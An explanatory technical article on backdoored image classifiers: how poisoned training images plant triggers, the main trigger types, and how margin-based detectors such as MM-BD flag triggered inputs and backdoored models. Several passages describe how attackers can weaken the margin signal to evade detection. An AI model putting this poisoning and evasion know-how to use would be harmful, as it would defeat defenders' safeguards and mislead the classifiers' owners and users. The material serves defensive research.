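# Detecting backdoor triggers at test time from the logit margins of image classifiers

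## Backdoored image classifiers and what a test-time detector measures

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as digits, types of road sign or people's names. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted in a classifier. It makes the classifier return a class the attacker chose when an image carries a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger. On ordinary images the classifier works as its owner expects. A test-time detector looks for signs of a trigger in each image that reaches a classifier already in use, so that the owner can reject the answers to triggered images. Several detectors do this using the margin, the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest class scores.

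In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign detector with a backdoor of this kind. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels of the training images. An attacker who can add images to the training set can therefore influence what the network learns. In *BadNets*, the attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, labels them as the attack requires, and trains on the enlarged set in the normal way. Because the trigger predicts the label of every image that carries it, the network learns that association along with the others in the training data. The attack changes only the weights and leaves the architecture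 as the customer specified it.

Let f be the classifier, x a clean image and y its true class, and let B(x) be the same image with the trigger inserted. The attacker wants f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c(y), where c maps each true class to the output the attacker wants. An all-to-one attack uses the same target class for every y. An all-to-all attack shifts every class by one, so the classifier labels a triggered 3 as a 4. The true class of the triggered image is called the source class, and an attacker may restrict the attack to a single source class, such as stop signs. If there is one target class and the defender knows which, the defender only needs to check images that the classifier assigns to that class. In an all-to-all attack, a triggered image can be assigned to any class, so the defender can't use the predicted class to rule images out.

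An attacker may need to poison very few images, few enough that one dishonest member of a data collection team could add them. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on face recognition networks trained on about 600,000 images, in which the attacker neither knew the network nor saw its training data. Around 50 poisoned images made a pattern such as a pair of glasses work as a trigger in over 90% of attempts. Five were enough to make slightly noisy versions of one particular photograph pass as the target person.

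*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) sorts attackers by how much they control. A basic attacker can only add images to the training set. An advanced attacker can also train a stand-in network to refine the trigger, or can run the victim's training, as an outside contractor might. An adaptive attacker fully controls training, knows which defence is in place and trains the network to evade it.

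### Why validation accuracy does not reveal it

Someone who buys or downloads a network normally tests it on a validation set of held-out labelled images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. These images are clean and don't activate the backdoor, so the test measures how often f(x) = y but doesn't evaluate f(B(x)).

Two figures describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. The attacker wants both to be high, and only the attacker can measure the attack success rate.

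Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of source and target digit on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On triggered digits, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's target digit at least 99.91% of the time. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, report similar results on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network without a backdoor reached 93.9% accuracy on clean images, while six backdoored ones reached between 93.2% and 93.8%, with attack success rates from 94% to over 99%.

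A backdoor sometimes lowers clean accuracy. In *BadNets*, one road-sign network with a picture of a bomb as its trigger lost only about three percentage points of average accuracy, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer might have noticed this drop by comparing the network with a clean one, but most buyers don't have a clean one, and low accuracy on one class can have many causes other than a backdoor.

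Papers do not always calculate attack success rates in the same way. Li and colleagues count only images from the attack's source classes. Chen and colleagues count a success only when the network's confidence in the target class exceeds 0.85.

### The kinds of trigger

The triggers below recur throughout the literature on detection. In the formulas, every operation applies pixel by pixel.

- A patch overwrites a small block of the image, as the single pixel and the stickers do in *BadNets*. If m is a mask equal to 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere, and u is the patch, the triggered image is (1 − m)·x + m·u.
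- A blended pattern mixes a second picture k into the image at a ratio α, giving α·k + (1 − α)·x. Chen and colleagues used a cartoon and random noise, and they point out that an attacker can blend faintly in training, to escape notice, and more strongly at test time.
- A faint global pattern adds a tiny shift v across the whole image, x + v, clipped to the valid range of pixel values. The usual example is a chessboard with a shift of about 3 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, whereas *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) uses 50 steps for a small L-shaped pattern.
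- A warp bends the image slightly and adds nothing to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use one fixed, smooth warp as the trigger, and train the network to ignore other warps so that it responds to that one alone.
- An input-specific trigger differs from image to image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a second network to draw a pattern for each image, and train the classifier to ignore a pattern drawn for a different image.
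- A clean-label attack poisons only images whose labels are right. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) does this by altering the images so that they are harder to classify, which leaves the trigger as the easier thing to learn.
- A clean-image attack works the other way round: in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) the attacker falsifies a small fraction of the training labels and leaves every training image untouched. The trigger then has to be something that some of the images already contain.

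Inspecting images by eye is a poor safeguard against several of these triggers. In *WaNet*'s human test, people mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of the patched images.

It is less clear how much poisoned data a clean-label attack needs. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes these attacks as generally weaker, needing a higher poisoning rate and succeeding less often. But *Narcissus* (2022) reports a working clean-label attack that poisons 0.05% of the training set, so the weakness seems to come more from particular methods than from the clean-label approach itself.

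In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with six of these triggers in all-to-one attacks. Their average results before any defence give a fair idea of the attacks a detector faces.

| Trigger | Setting | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | honest training | 91.4 | not applicable |
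| Patch | 3 × 3 pixels, fixed position | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| Blended | the same patch at a ratio of 0.2 | 91.6 | 95.1 |
| Chessboard | shift of 3/255 | 91.3 | 99.3 |
| Warp | as in *WaNet* | 90.9 | 96.3 |
| Input-specific | pattern from a generator network | 90.7 | 94.3 |
| Clean-label | labels left correct | 88.7 | 94.1 |

Only the clean-label attack lowers clean accuracy by more than a point. Defenders don't know in advance which attack in the table they face, so a detector designed for one kind of trigger, such as one that searches for patches, leaves the classifier open to the other attacks.

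### Logits, softmax and margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, its logit. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. If z_c is the logit of class c, its softmax probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)),

where K is the number of classes. The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence.

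The margin of a class is its own logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. Take a classifier with four classes and these logits for one image:

| Airplane | Bird | Cat | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The classifier predicts bird and the runner-up is cat, so the margin is 9.0 − 4.0 = 5.0. Softmax gives bird a probability of 0.991. Every other class has a negative margin (cat has 4.0 − 9.0 = −5.0), so "the margin" of an image normally means the margin of the predicted class.

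Confidence rises with the margin but soon levels off near 1. With two classes and a margin of m, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). With ten classes, it is at least 1 / (1 + 9·exp(−m)), and it equals this minimum when the other nine classes tie for second place.

| Margin | Confidence with two classes | Lowest confidence with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.943 |
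| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.99999998 |

The two-class confidence rises by less than 0.00005 as the margin goes from 10 to 20, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence at 20 to exactly 1. An accurate network already assigns confidence close to 1 to many clean images, so a trigger that doubled the margin would be obvious in the margin but hardly show in the confidence. Triggers often enlarge the margin because the network overfits to a pattern that appears repeatedly in training.

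A defender can still calculate the margin from a full list of probabilities at full precision, since it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the highest probability to the second highest. A service that returns only the winning label, or a confidence rounded to two decimals, doesn't provide enough information for this calculation.

A margin of 20 can mean different things in different networks, because doubling all the logits doubles every margin without changing any prediction. A margin is therefore large or small only relative to the margins the same network produces on clean images.

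### Three tasks, and what the defender has to work with

Work on backdoors mixes up three jobs that need different evidence.

Model-level detection checks each model for a backdoor, normally once before deployment. If it finds one and a replacement exists, the owner discards the model. Test-time detection checks each input image for a trigger for as long as the model is in use. Repair changes how the model computes its outputs so that triggers lose their effect, ideally with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

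A test-time detector checks whether an individual image contains a backdoor trigger. Li and colleagues point out that knowing that a network has a backdoor into class 9 does not establish whether an image it classifies as a 9 is really a 9. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, note that a detector working during operation could also help identify who is using the backdoor.

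Test-time detectors can use the results of model inspection and repair. Li and colleagues' detector uses the target class and an estimate of the trigger from an earlier check of the model. Wang and colleagues (2023) compare the original network with a repaired copy. When an image appears to contain a trigger, they either reject it or use the repaired copy's prediction.

The defender usually has at least some access to the trained model. Someone who downloaded the network can read its logits and the outputs of its internal layers. Someone who pays for a remote service may see only the final label. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector designed for this label-only setting. The defender often also has a small set of trusted clean images. Li and colleagues use 100 per class, which is too few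 to train a replacement network. Xiang and colleagues argue that such a set is easy to get and need not overlap with the training data. For example, if the supplier trained a dog-breed classifier on one public database, the defender can use images from another.

The defender cannot access the training set, because the supplier keeps it private or has lost it. The defender also has no honestly trained network for the same task, since having one would make the suspect network unnecessary. The defender does not know the trigger or the source classes, and in most settings does not know whether there is a backdoor. The defender's one advantage is that the attacker must submit a triggered image to use the backdoor, which gives the detector a chance to examine an image containing the trigger.

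### From a number to a verdict

Every detector of this kind reduces an image to a number, called the detection statistic, and flags the image if that number is extreme. The statistic might be the margin itself or, as in the 2023 method of Wang and colleagues, how much the margin falls when the defender limits the network's internal signals. The terms used to describe this decision come from hypothesis testing, and a small invented example illustrates most of them.

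Suppose that larger values of the statistic are more suspicious, and that on clean images it follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. This curve is the null distribution, the distribution of the statistic when no trigger is present. The p-value of an image is the probability, under the null distribution, of a value at least as extreme as the image's score. An image that scores 5, three standard deviations above the mean, has a p-value of 0.00135, so about one clean image in 740 would score as high. The p-value is not the probability that the image is clean, which also depends on how often attackers send triggered images. An image that scores 3.5 has a p-value of 0.067, which is not unusual for a clean image.

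Wang and colleagues flag an image when its p-value is below 0.005, which in the example means a score above a threshold of 4.58. By construction, the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of clean images. This is the false rejection rate, which many papers call the false positive rate. In practice the rate can differ from 0.5%, since the defender has to estimate the null distribution from the few clean images available.

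A detector can also miss triggered images. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve with mean 6 and the same spread. About 7.7% of them score below 4.58, so the detector accepts them. This share is the miss rate, though papers often report its complement, the true positive rate, which is 92.3% here. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 reduces the miss rate to 0.6% but raises the false rejection rate to 6.7%, so the detector would reject 67 of 1,000 clean images instead of 5.

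The example supplies both curves, but a real defender can estimate only the curve for clean images, using the clean set. The curve for triggered images depends on a trigger that the defender has never seen. The defender therefore has to set the threshold from the clean images alone, and the miss rate stays unknown unless the defender builds test attacks and measures it on them.

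## Why a trigger can enlarge the margin, and when it does not

The margin is a useful detection statistic only if triggers push it outside the range that clean images produce. The main reason to expect this is that a network trained on poisoned images tends to overfit to the trigger, learning it more strongly than it needs to. *MM-BD* (Wang et al.) makes this argument with a small worked example and a short proof for a simplified network.

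### Overfitting to a repeated pattern

The natural features of a class vary a great deal. Birds belong to many species, and photographs show them from different angles and in different light. But a trigger looks the same in every poisoned image. It also appears alongside the features of the source class, so the network can fit the attacker's label only if the trigger outweighs those features.

Wang and colleagues argue that this repetition makes the network overfit, which widens the margin in two ways. Neurons that raise the target class's logit respond abnormally strongly to the trigger, and the logits of all the other classes fall. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) point out that the usual activation function, ReLU, makes these strong responses easier. ReLU turns negative signals into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged,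 so it sets no upper limit on a neuron's response.

To show the second effect, Wang and colleagues took two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one clean and one with a single-pixel backdoor that targets the class "deer". For each classifier, they searched for the input with the largest possible deer logit. The other nine logits were clearly lower in the backdoored classifier, although the search was not designed to lower them. This comparison illustrates the effect, but one pair of classifiers can't show how common it is.

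Wang and colleagues also plotted the margin for a problem with two-dimensional inputs. Each of three classes is a mixture of many Gaussian clusters, which imitates the variety of natural features, and the training set has 500 points per class. They added either 10 or 100 poisoned points labeled 3 and trained a small network each time.

| Poisoned points | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Largest margin of class 3 |
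|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 91% | 92% | abnormally large |
| 100 | nearly 91% | 99% | abnormally large, and more obviously so |

An attacker who poisons more data to make the attack reliable therefore also makes it easier to detect. But the last column shows the maximum margin, the highest value class 3 reaches anywhere in the plane, and an actual triggered point may not be near that maximum.

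If the overfitting explanation is right, a trigger should move an image into the target class by a separate mechanism, without making the image resemble that class. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) compared the internal features that a network computes for different images, counting only the features that help it recognise the target class. Their similarity score is 0 when two images have none of these features in common and 1 when their features match in direction.

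In CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch trigger, source-class images had a similarity score of 0.39 with target-class images. Adding the patch lowered the score to 0.32, so it did not make the images look more like the target class. Five of the other seven triggers, including the warp and the chessboard, gave the same result. However, input-specific triggers raised the score from 0.24 to 0.58, and a trigger that reduces the number of colours in the image raised it from 0.26 to 0.63. With these two, the network seems to rely on features similar to those of the target class, so the overfitting argument is weaker.

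### The derivation for a linear model

The proof in *MM-BD* assumes that every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, g_c(x) = w_c·x, where w_c is the list of weights for class c. The trigger is a fixed pattern v that the attacker adds to a clean image x of source class s, and t is the target class. The proof also assumes that after training, every training image, clean or poisoned, has a margin of at least τ for its label.

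1. The clean image has the label s, so w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ.
2. The poisoned copy has the label t, so w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ.
3. Weighted sums can be split, so line 2 is the same as (w_t·x − w_s·x) + (w_t·v − w_s·v) ≥ τ.
4. By line 1, the first bracket in line 3 is at most −τ.
5. The second bracket must make up the difference, so w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ.

Suppose τ = 3, which with two classes means a confidence of at least 95%. On the clean image of a stop sign, the "stop" logit exceeds the "speed limit" logit by at least 3. On the poisoned copy, the "speed limit" logit must exceed the "stop" logit by at least 3. The trigger has to cancel the first lead and create the second, so it must add at least 6 more to the "speed limit" logit than to the "stop" logit. Adding a constant to each logit, as real networks do, does not change this bound, because the constants cancel between lines 1 and 2.

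Real networks are not linear. Wang and colleagues therefore give an approximate version in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, which replaces the difference in weights with a gradient:

v·∇(g_t − g_s)(x) > 2τ.

The gradient measures how quickly the target's lead over the source class grows as the clean image changes slightly. The linear approximation holds only if the trigger v is small enough that the network behaves almost linearly between x and x + v. A patch that overwrites nine pixels with noise may not be small enough.

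### What the derivation leaves open

The figure of 2τ applies to the trigger alone. A triggered image still contains the features of its source class, which counteract the trigger, and line 2 guarantees a margin of only τ. Clean images have the same guarantee, so the derivation gives no reason to expect larger margins on triggered images than on clean ones.

In a linear model with two classes, the trigger shifts every image's margin toward the target class by the same amount D. If an attacker poisons copies of three source images with clean margins of 3, 5 and 8, the image with a margin of 8 is the hardest to turn. D must be at least 8 + 3 = 11 to cancel that margin and leave a margin of 3 for the target class.

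| Clean margin | Margin with the trigger if D = 11 | Margin with the trigger if D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 8 | 3 | 12 |

With D = 11, the attack works on all three images, and the triggered images have margins of 3, 6 and 8, almost the same as the clean images' 3, 5 and 8. Any cut-off that accepts the three clean images also accepts the triggered ones. With D = 20, a cut-off of 10 separates the two groups. Detecting a trigger from the margin therefore depends on the network learning the trigger more strongly than the training labels require. The overfitting claim is that networks do this, and only experiments can support it.

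The comparison between classes also has gaps. Wang and colleagues point out that the target class can reach a margin of at least 2τ, whereas legitimate images are guaranteed only τ. Both values are lower bounds, so a clean class with distinctive features may reach a margin far above 2τ. The derivation also compares the target only with the source class. If every other class is a source, 2τ is a lower bound on the margin of v, but if stop signs are the only source, a third class could have a high logit on v and reduce the margin.

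### A cut-off on the raw margin

The simplest detector based on this signal flags an image if its raw margin exceeds a cut-off that few images in the clean set reach. It needs one pass through the network and no knowledge of the trigger.

A sharp, typical photograph of a distinctive object can have a very large margin even without a trigger. The cut-off has to lie above most such clean images, so the test can miss many triggered ones. Suppose that clean margins follow a bell curve with mean 9 and standard deviation 3, and that triggers raise the mean to 13 without changing the spread. A false rejection rate of 1% then requires a cut-off of about 16, and 84% of triggered images fall below it. Accepting a false rejection rate of 5% lowers the cut-off to 13.9, but the test still misses 62% of triggered images.

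The attacker also has some control over the margin, through the strength of the trigger and the choice of source images. In the linear model, a trigger at half strength contributes half as much. With D = 20, the source image with a clean margin of 3 gets a margin of 17 at full strength and 7 at half strength. At half strength, the classifier still returns the target class, but the margin looks ordinary.

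Measurements of the maximum margin don't show how well this detector works, because they concern the most extreme input that a search can find. A test by Wang and colleagues in their 2023 work on activation bounding is more relevant. For each of six attacks, they used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images to measure how far an image's margin falls when the defender caps the network's internal signals. The falls for clean and triggered images separated clearly for the patch and clean-label attacks, both of which used a visible 3 × 3 patch, but overlapped for the other four. Raw margins could overlap more or less than this. The fall compares each image with itself, which removes much of the natural variation between easy and difficult images, whereas a cut-off on the raw margin removes none of it.

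### Attacks that leave a weak signal

When fewer training images are poisoned, the network sees the trigger less often and has less chance to overfit to it. In the clean-label attacks that Wang and colleagues tested in *MM-BD*, lowering the poisoning rate weakened both the attack and the margin signal. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack succeeded on 94% of triggered images, and the target class's maximum margin was an outlier in all ten classifiers. At 0.4%, the attack succeeded on 11% of triggered images, and the margin was an outlier in one of ten classifiers. If this pattern held for all attacks, the defender would miss only those that rarely succeed.

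Yang and colleagues found that a trigger does not always enlarge the margin enough for the maximum-margin test to detect it. They used the lowest poisoning rate that gave each attack a success rate of about 90%, and applied the test five times to each of ten classifiers. Detection depended on the number of source classes as well as the poisoning rate. With 5% of the training images poisoned by a warp, the test found the backdoor in 90% of trials when all other classes were sources, but in none when there was a single source class, even though the single-source attack had the higher success rate (91% compared with 84%). This fits the derivation, in which a trigger with one source class only has to overcome that class.

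An attacker can weaken the signal further by also putting the trigger on correctly labelled training images. Yang and colleagues did this with some images from classes that were neither source nor target. The network then has to learn that the trigger changes the answer only for the source class, so it can't raise the target's logit whenever the trigger appears. For a single-source patch attack, this reduced detections from 66% of trials to 40%, while the attack success rate stayed at 92%.

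A high attack success rate doesn't ensure a large margin, even when all other classes are sources. The colour-reducing trigger worked on 99.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, yet the maximum-margin test never found it, although the test found the same kind of trigger every time on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The test may have failed on CIFAR-10 because the triggered images strongly resemble the target class, but Yang and colleagues did not check this directly.

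Faint global patterns also weaken the signal, by spreading it over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1. The chessboard trigger raises half of them by 3/255. In a linear model, it adds 6 to the target's lead if the weight difference is only 0.33 at each value it changes. A trigger that raises a single pixel by 75/255 in all three colours requires a difference of 6.8, about twenty times as much.

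Measurements inside real networks agree with this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that the chessboard produced activations only slightly larger than those of clean images, whereas a patch greatly enlarged the activations of some neurons. They suggest that the network learns a faint pattern through moderate changes in many neurons. These changes can still add up in the logits. The target's maximum margin stood out in 27 of 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers with the chessboard backdoor, but in only 7 of 10 on GTSRB. Faint patterns are therefore a greater problem for a defence that caps large activations than for one that uses the margin.

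Some training methods reduce the margins of every class. Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored networks with differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of each training image and adds noise. All the margins shrank, but the target class's margin still stood out in all five. Clean accuracy was only 58%, so few owners would have used these classifiers.

### Large margins without a backdoor

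A clean classifier can also overfit to one class, often because of class imbalance, where the training set contains far more images of that class than of the others. Wang and colleagues trained clean CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images of every class except trucks, and on larger numbers of trucks. Their test raised no false alarm when the surplus of trucks was moderate, but when it was severe, the maximum margin for trucks became an outlier and the test wrongly reported a backdoor.

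Class imbalance doesn't explain why backdoored networks have large margins. Poisoning can unbalance a training set, since the attacker's images often all have the target label. To check whether this caused the large margins, Wang and colleagues trained a network on a poisoned set with exactly 4,000 images per class. The target's margin was still an extreme outlier (p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷).

Accuracy can help distinguish class imbalance from a backdoor, because imbalance lowers accuracy on the rare classes, while a successful backdoor leaves accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 100 times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. It reached 73% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 93% for a network trained on balanced data. Training for 1,000 passes through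 the data instead of 200 worsened the bias, raising accuracy on the common classes and lowering it on the two rarest.

They also capped the network's activations, choosing the caps with a small balanced set of clean images and a penalty on large maximum margins. This raised accuracy to 81%, but caps chosen without the penalty gave 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether large margins caused the errors.

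A network can have high accuracy and a large margin without having a backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained a clean network with an extra term that rewarded a large maximum margin for one class. Its accuracy was a normal 91.4%, but their test falsely detected a backdoor, with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. An honest supplier would have no reason to train a network this way.

Natural features are harder to rule out. Some classes have a feature so consistent and distinctive that it works like a trigger, which researchers call a natural or intrinsic backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines it as a fixed change to an image that alters a normally trained network's answer but not a person's. The examples include changes that caused every tested cat to be classified as a bird. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes deer antlers as a natural backdoor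 in CIFAR-10, since adding them to images of other classes makes a network more likely to answer "deer". Similarly, a small alteration can make a network classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as "tennis ball".

Natural features can also reinforce a planted trigger. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), the target is a person who wears black glasses in most of their photographs, and the trigger is a pair of sunglasses. The sunglasses resemble the black glasses, which helps the network learn them as a dominant feature of that person.

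Strong natural features can give one class in a clean classifier an unusually large margin, causing a false alarm. Yang and colleagues point out that they can also give other classes in a backdoored classifier margins that rival the target's, so the target no longer stands out. The problem probably depends on the data. *Universal Soldier* (2023) reports that triggers are stronger than relatively simple class features, but warns that traffic signs and larger datasets may contain natural features of comparable strength.

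It is unclear what a detector that examines individual images should flag. It should pass a real deer with large antlers but flag a photograph of a horse with antlers pasted on, even though no one has tampered with the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, nothing fundamental distinguishes a trigger from a feature that was already there. A detector based on large margins relies on one such assumption, that the attacker's pattern affects the logits more than any natural feature does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably tell intrinsic backdoors from planted ones, and describe a general solution as an open problem.

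## Checking each class of a classifier before deployment

A defender can check the classifier itself before checking any images. An alarm at this stage is a reason to replace the classifier or monitor it closely, and it identifies a suspected target class. If there is only one target class, the test-time detector can then ignore images that the classifier assigns to other classes. Suppose 10,000 clean images arrive, spread evenly over ten classes, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the images it examines. It flags 50 clean images if it examines every class, but only 5 if it examines one. However, if the check identifies the wrong class, the detector never examines the triggered images.

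MM-BD is the main check of this kind that uses margins. Wang and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2022 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. It estimates the maximum margin of each class and flags the classifier if one class's maximum is far above the others. It needs no clean images and assumes nothing about the type of trigger, but the defender must have the network itself because the method uses gradients to search for each maximum.

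### Searching for the maximum margin

For each class c, the search works as follows.

1. Start from an image whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the margin of class c and its gradient, which gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise the margin fastest.
3. Move the image a small step in that direction, and reset any pixel value outside the range to the nearest limit.
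4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin changes by less than one part in 100,000 from one step to the next.
5. Do all this from 30 random images and keep the largest margin, r_c.

This procedure is called gradient ascent. It stops at a local maximum, where no small change to the image increases the margin, so r_c may be lower than the true maximum margin. Starting from many images reduces this risk. At 30 searches per class, a classifier with ten classes needs 300 searches, and one with 200 classes needs 6,000.

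A simpler search would maximise the logit of class c and then compute the margin. Wang and colleagues tried this on a clean classifier for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Raising the "plunger" logit raised the "drumstick" logit almost as much, probably because the objects look alike, so the margin for plungers stayed small. When many classes have a close neighbour, a class without one looks like an outlier and can cause a false alarm. Maximising the margin directly gave most classes fairly large margins.

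### Turning the margins into a p-value

If there is a backdoor, its target class should have the largest of the K margins, r_max. MM-BD sets r_max aside and fits a Gamma distribution to the other K − 1 margins. The Gamma family consists of curves for positive quantities, with one parameter for shape and one for scale. The fitted curve serves as the null distribution, and H0(r) is the probability it gives to a margin of at most r. The p-value is

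p = 1 − H0(r_max)^(K−1).

MM-BD raises an alarm if p is below 0.05 and identifies the class with r_max as the target. It leaves r_max out when fitting the null distribution because a backdoor's large margin would widen the distribution and then look ordinary against it.

The exponent accounts for r_max being the largest of several values. Suppose K = 10 and H0(r_max) = 0.99. A single class has a 1% chance of a margin that large, but the chance that at least one of nine classes has one is 1 − 0.99^9 = 0.086, so MM-BD raises no alarm. With H0(r_max) = 0.999, the p-value is 0.009, and MM-BD raises an alarm. It does so only when H0(r_max) is above 0.9943, meaning that a single class has less than a 0.57% chance of such a margin under the null distribution.

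### Why the false alarm rate can exceed the nominal rate

A threshold of 0.05 produces false alarms for only approximately 5% of clean classifiers, even if the margins are independent draws from a Gamma distribution. The rate would be exactly 5% if p were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when there is no attack, as Wang and colleagues state.

One reason is that the exponent should be K instead of K − 1, because r_max is the largest of K margins and the probability that all K are at most r is H0(r)^K. With K − 1, a nominal rate of θ gives an actual rate of 1 − (1 − θ)^(K/(K−1)). For ten classes and θ = 5%, the actual rate is 5.5%, so the error is small.

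Leaving r_max out of the fit does more harm. In a clean classifier, the largest margin comes from the same distribution as the others, and removing it leaves margins that are lower on average than a random sample. The fitted curve then lies too far to the left, which makes r_max look more extreme than it is.

This bias can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose that clean margins follow an exponential distribution (a Gamma distribution with shape 1), and that the defender knows this and estimates only the mean. With ten classes, MM-BD then raises an alarm when r_max is more than 5.17 times the average of the other nine margins, which happens in 16.8% of clean classifiers.

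| Number of classes | False alarms if the null distribution is known (%) | False alarms if it is fitted without r_max (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 16.8 |
| 43 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Real margins may follow a different curve, and MM-BD also has to estimate its shape, so these percentages don't apply directly to real networks. But they show that the problem is worst when there are few classes.

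Wang and colleagues measured the actual error rates on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Nominal false alarm rate (%) | Observed false alarm rate (%) | Backdoors detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.3 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 88.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 85.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 82.3 |

The observed false alarm rate is more than twice the nominal rate at the 5% level and almost seven times the nominal rate at the 1% level. In the main comparison, the test flagged 4 of 30 clean classifiers (13.3%) at the 5% level. The strictest setting gave no false alarms and lost only nine points in detection, but the absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because a test with a true false alarm rate of 9.5% would still pass all 30 clean classifiers one time in twenty.

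Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms on CIFAR-10 to having only nine margins left for the fit. At a nominal rate of 0.5%, the threshold is a margin that about one class in 1,800 would exceed. Nine values provide almost no information about events that rare, so the threshold depends on the curve the defender chooses. If the nine margins have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a Gamma distribution puts the threshold at about 17.8, while a bell curve puts it at about 16.5. With nine values, the estimated standard deviation is also typically off by about a quarter. Changing it to 1.5 or 2.5 moves the Gamma threshold to 15.6 or 20.2.

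Having more classes reduces false alarms, though not always. There were no false alarms on TinyImageNet or on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, 10% of clean classifiers still caused an alarm, which Wang and colleagues attribute to class imbalance.

### Detection by type of trigger

The table below gives the percentage of backdoored classifiers for which MM-BD, at the 5% significance level, detected the backdoor and identified the correct target class. Most entries are based on 30 networks each, and those written as fractions are based on ten.

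| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, all other classes | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 86.7 | 90.0 | 6 of 10 | 73.3 | not tested |
| Single pixel | 83.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not tested |
| Patch of noise | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Patch of one colour | 76.7 | 100 | 90.0 | 86.7 | not tested |
| Blended patch | 86.7 | 100 | 10 of 10 | 100 | not tested |

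On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 98% of the backdoors that had all other classes as sources and 85% of those that had a single source class. It also detected all ten backdoors with a warp trigger and eight of ten with an input-specific trigger.

Detectors designed for one kind of trigger gave much less consistent results across trigger types. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign images from other classes to a given class. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, with all other classes as sources, it found 97% of the backdoors that used a patch of noise but only 37% of those that used a single pixel. The detector of Xiang and colleagues, which looks for small additive changes, found 13% of the noise-patch backdoors and 100% of the single-pixel ones. Both detectors also caused more false alarms than MM-BD.

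MM-BD was also faster than Neural Cleanse. On one graphics card, it took an average of 27 seconds to check a CIFAR-10 network, 37 seconds for GTSRB, 115 seconds for CIFAR-100 and just over eight minutes for TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse took about five minutes for CIFAR-10 and three hours for TinyImageNet.

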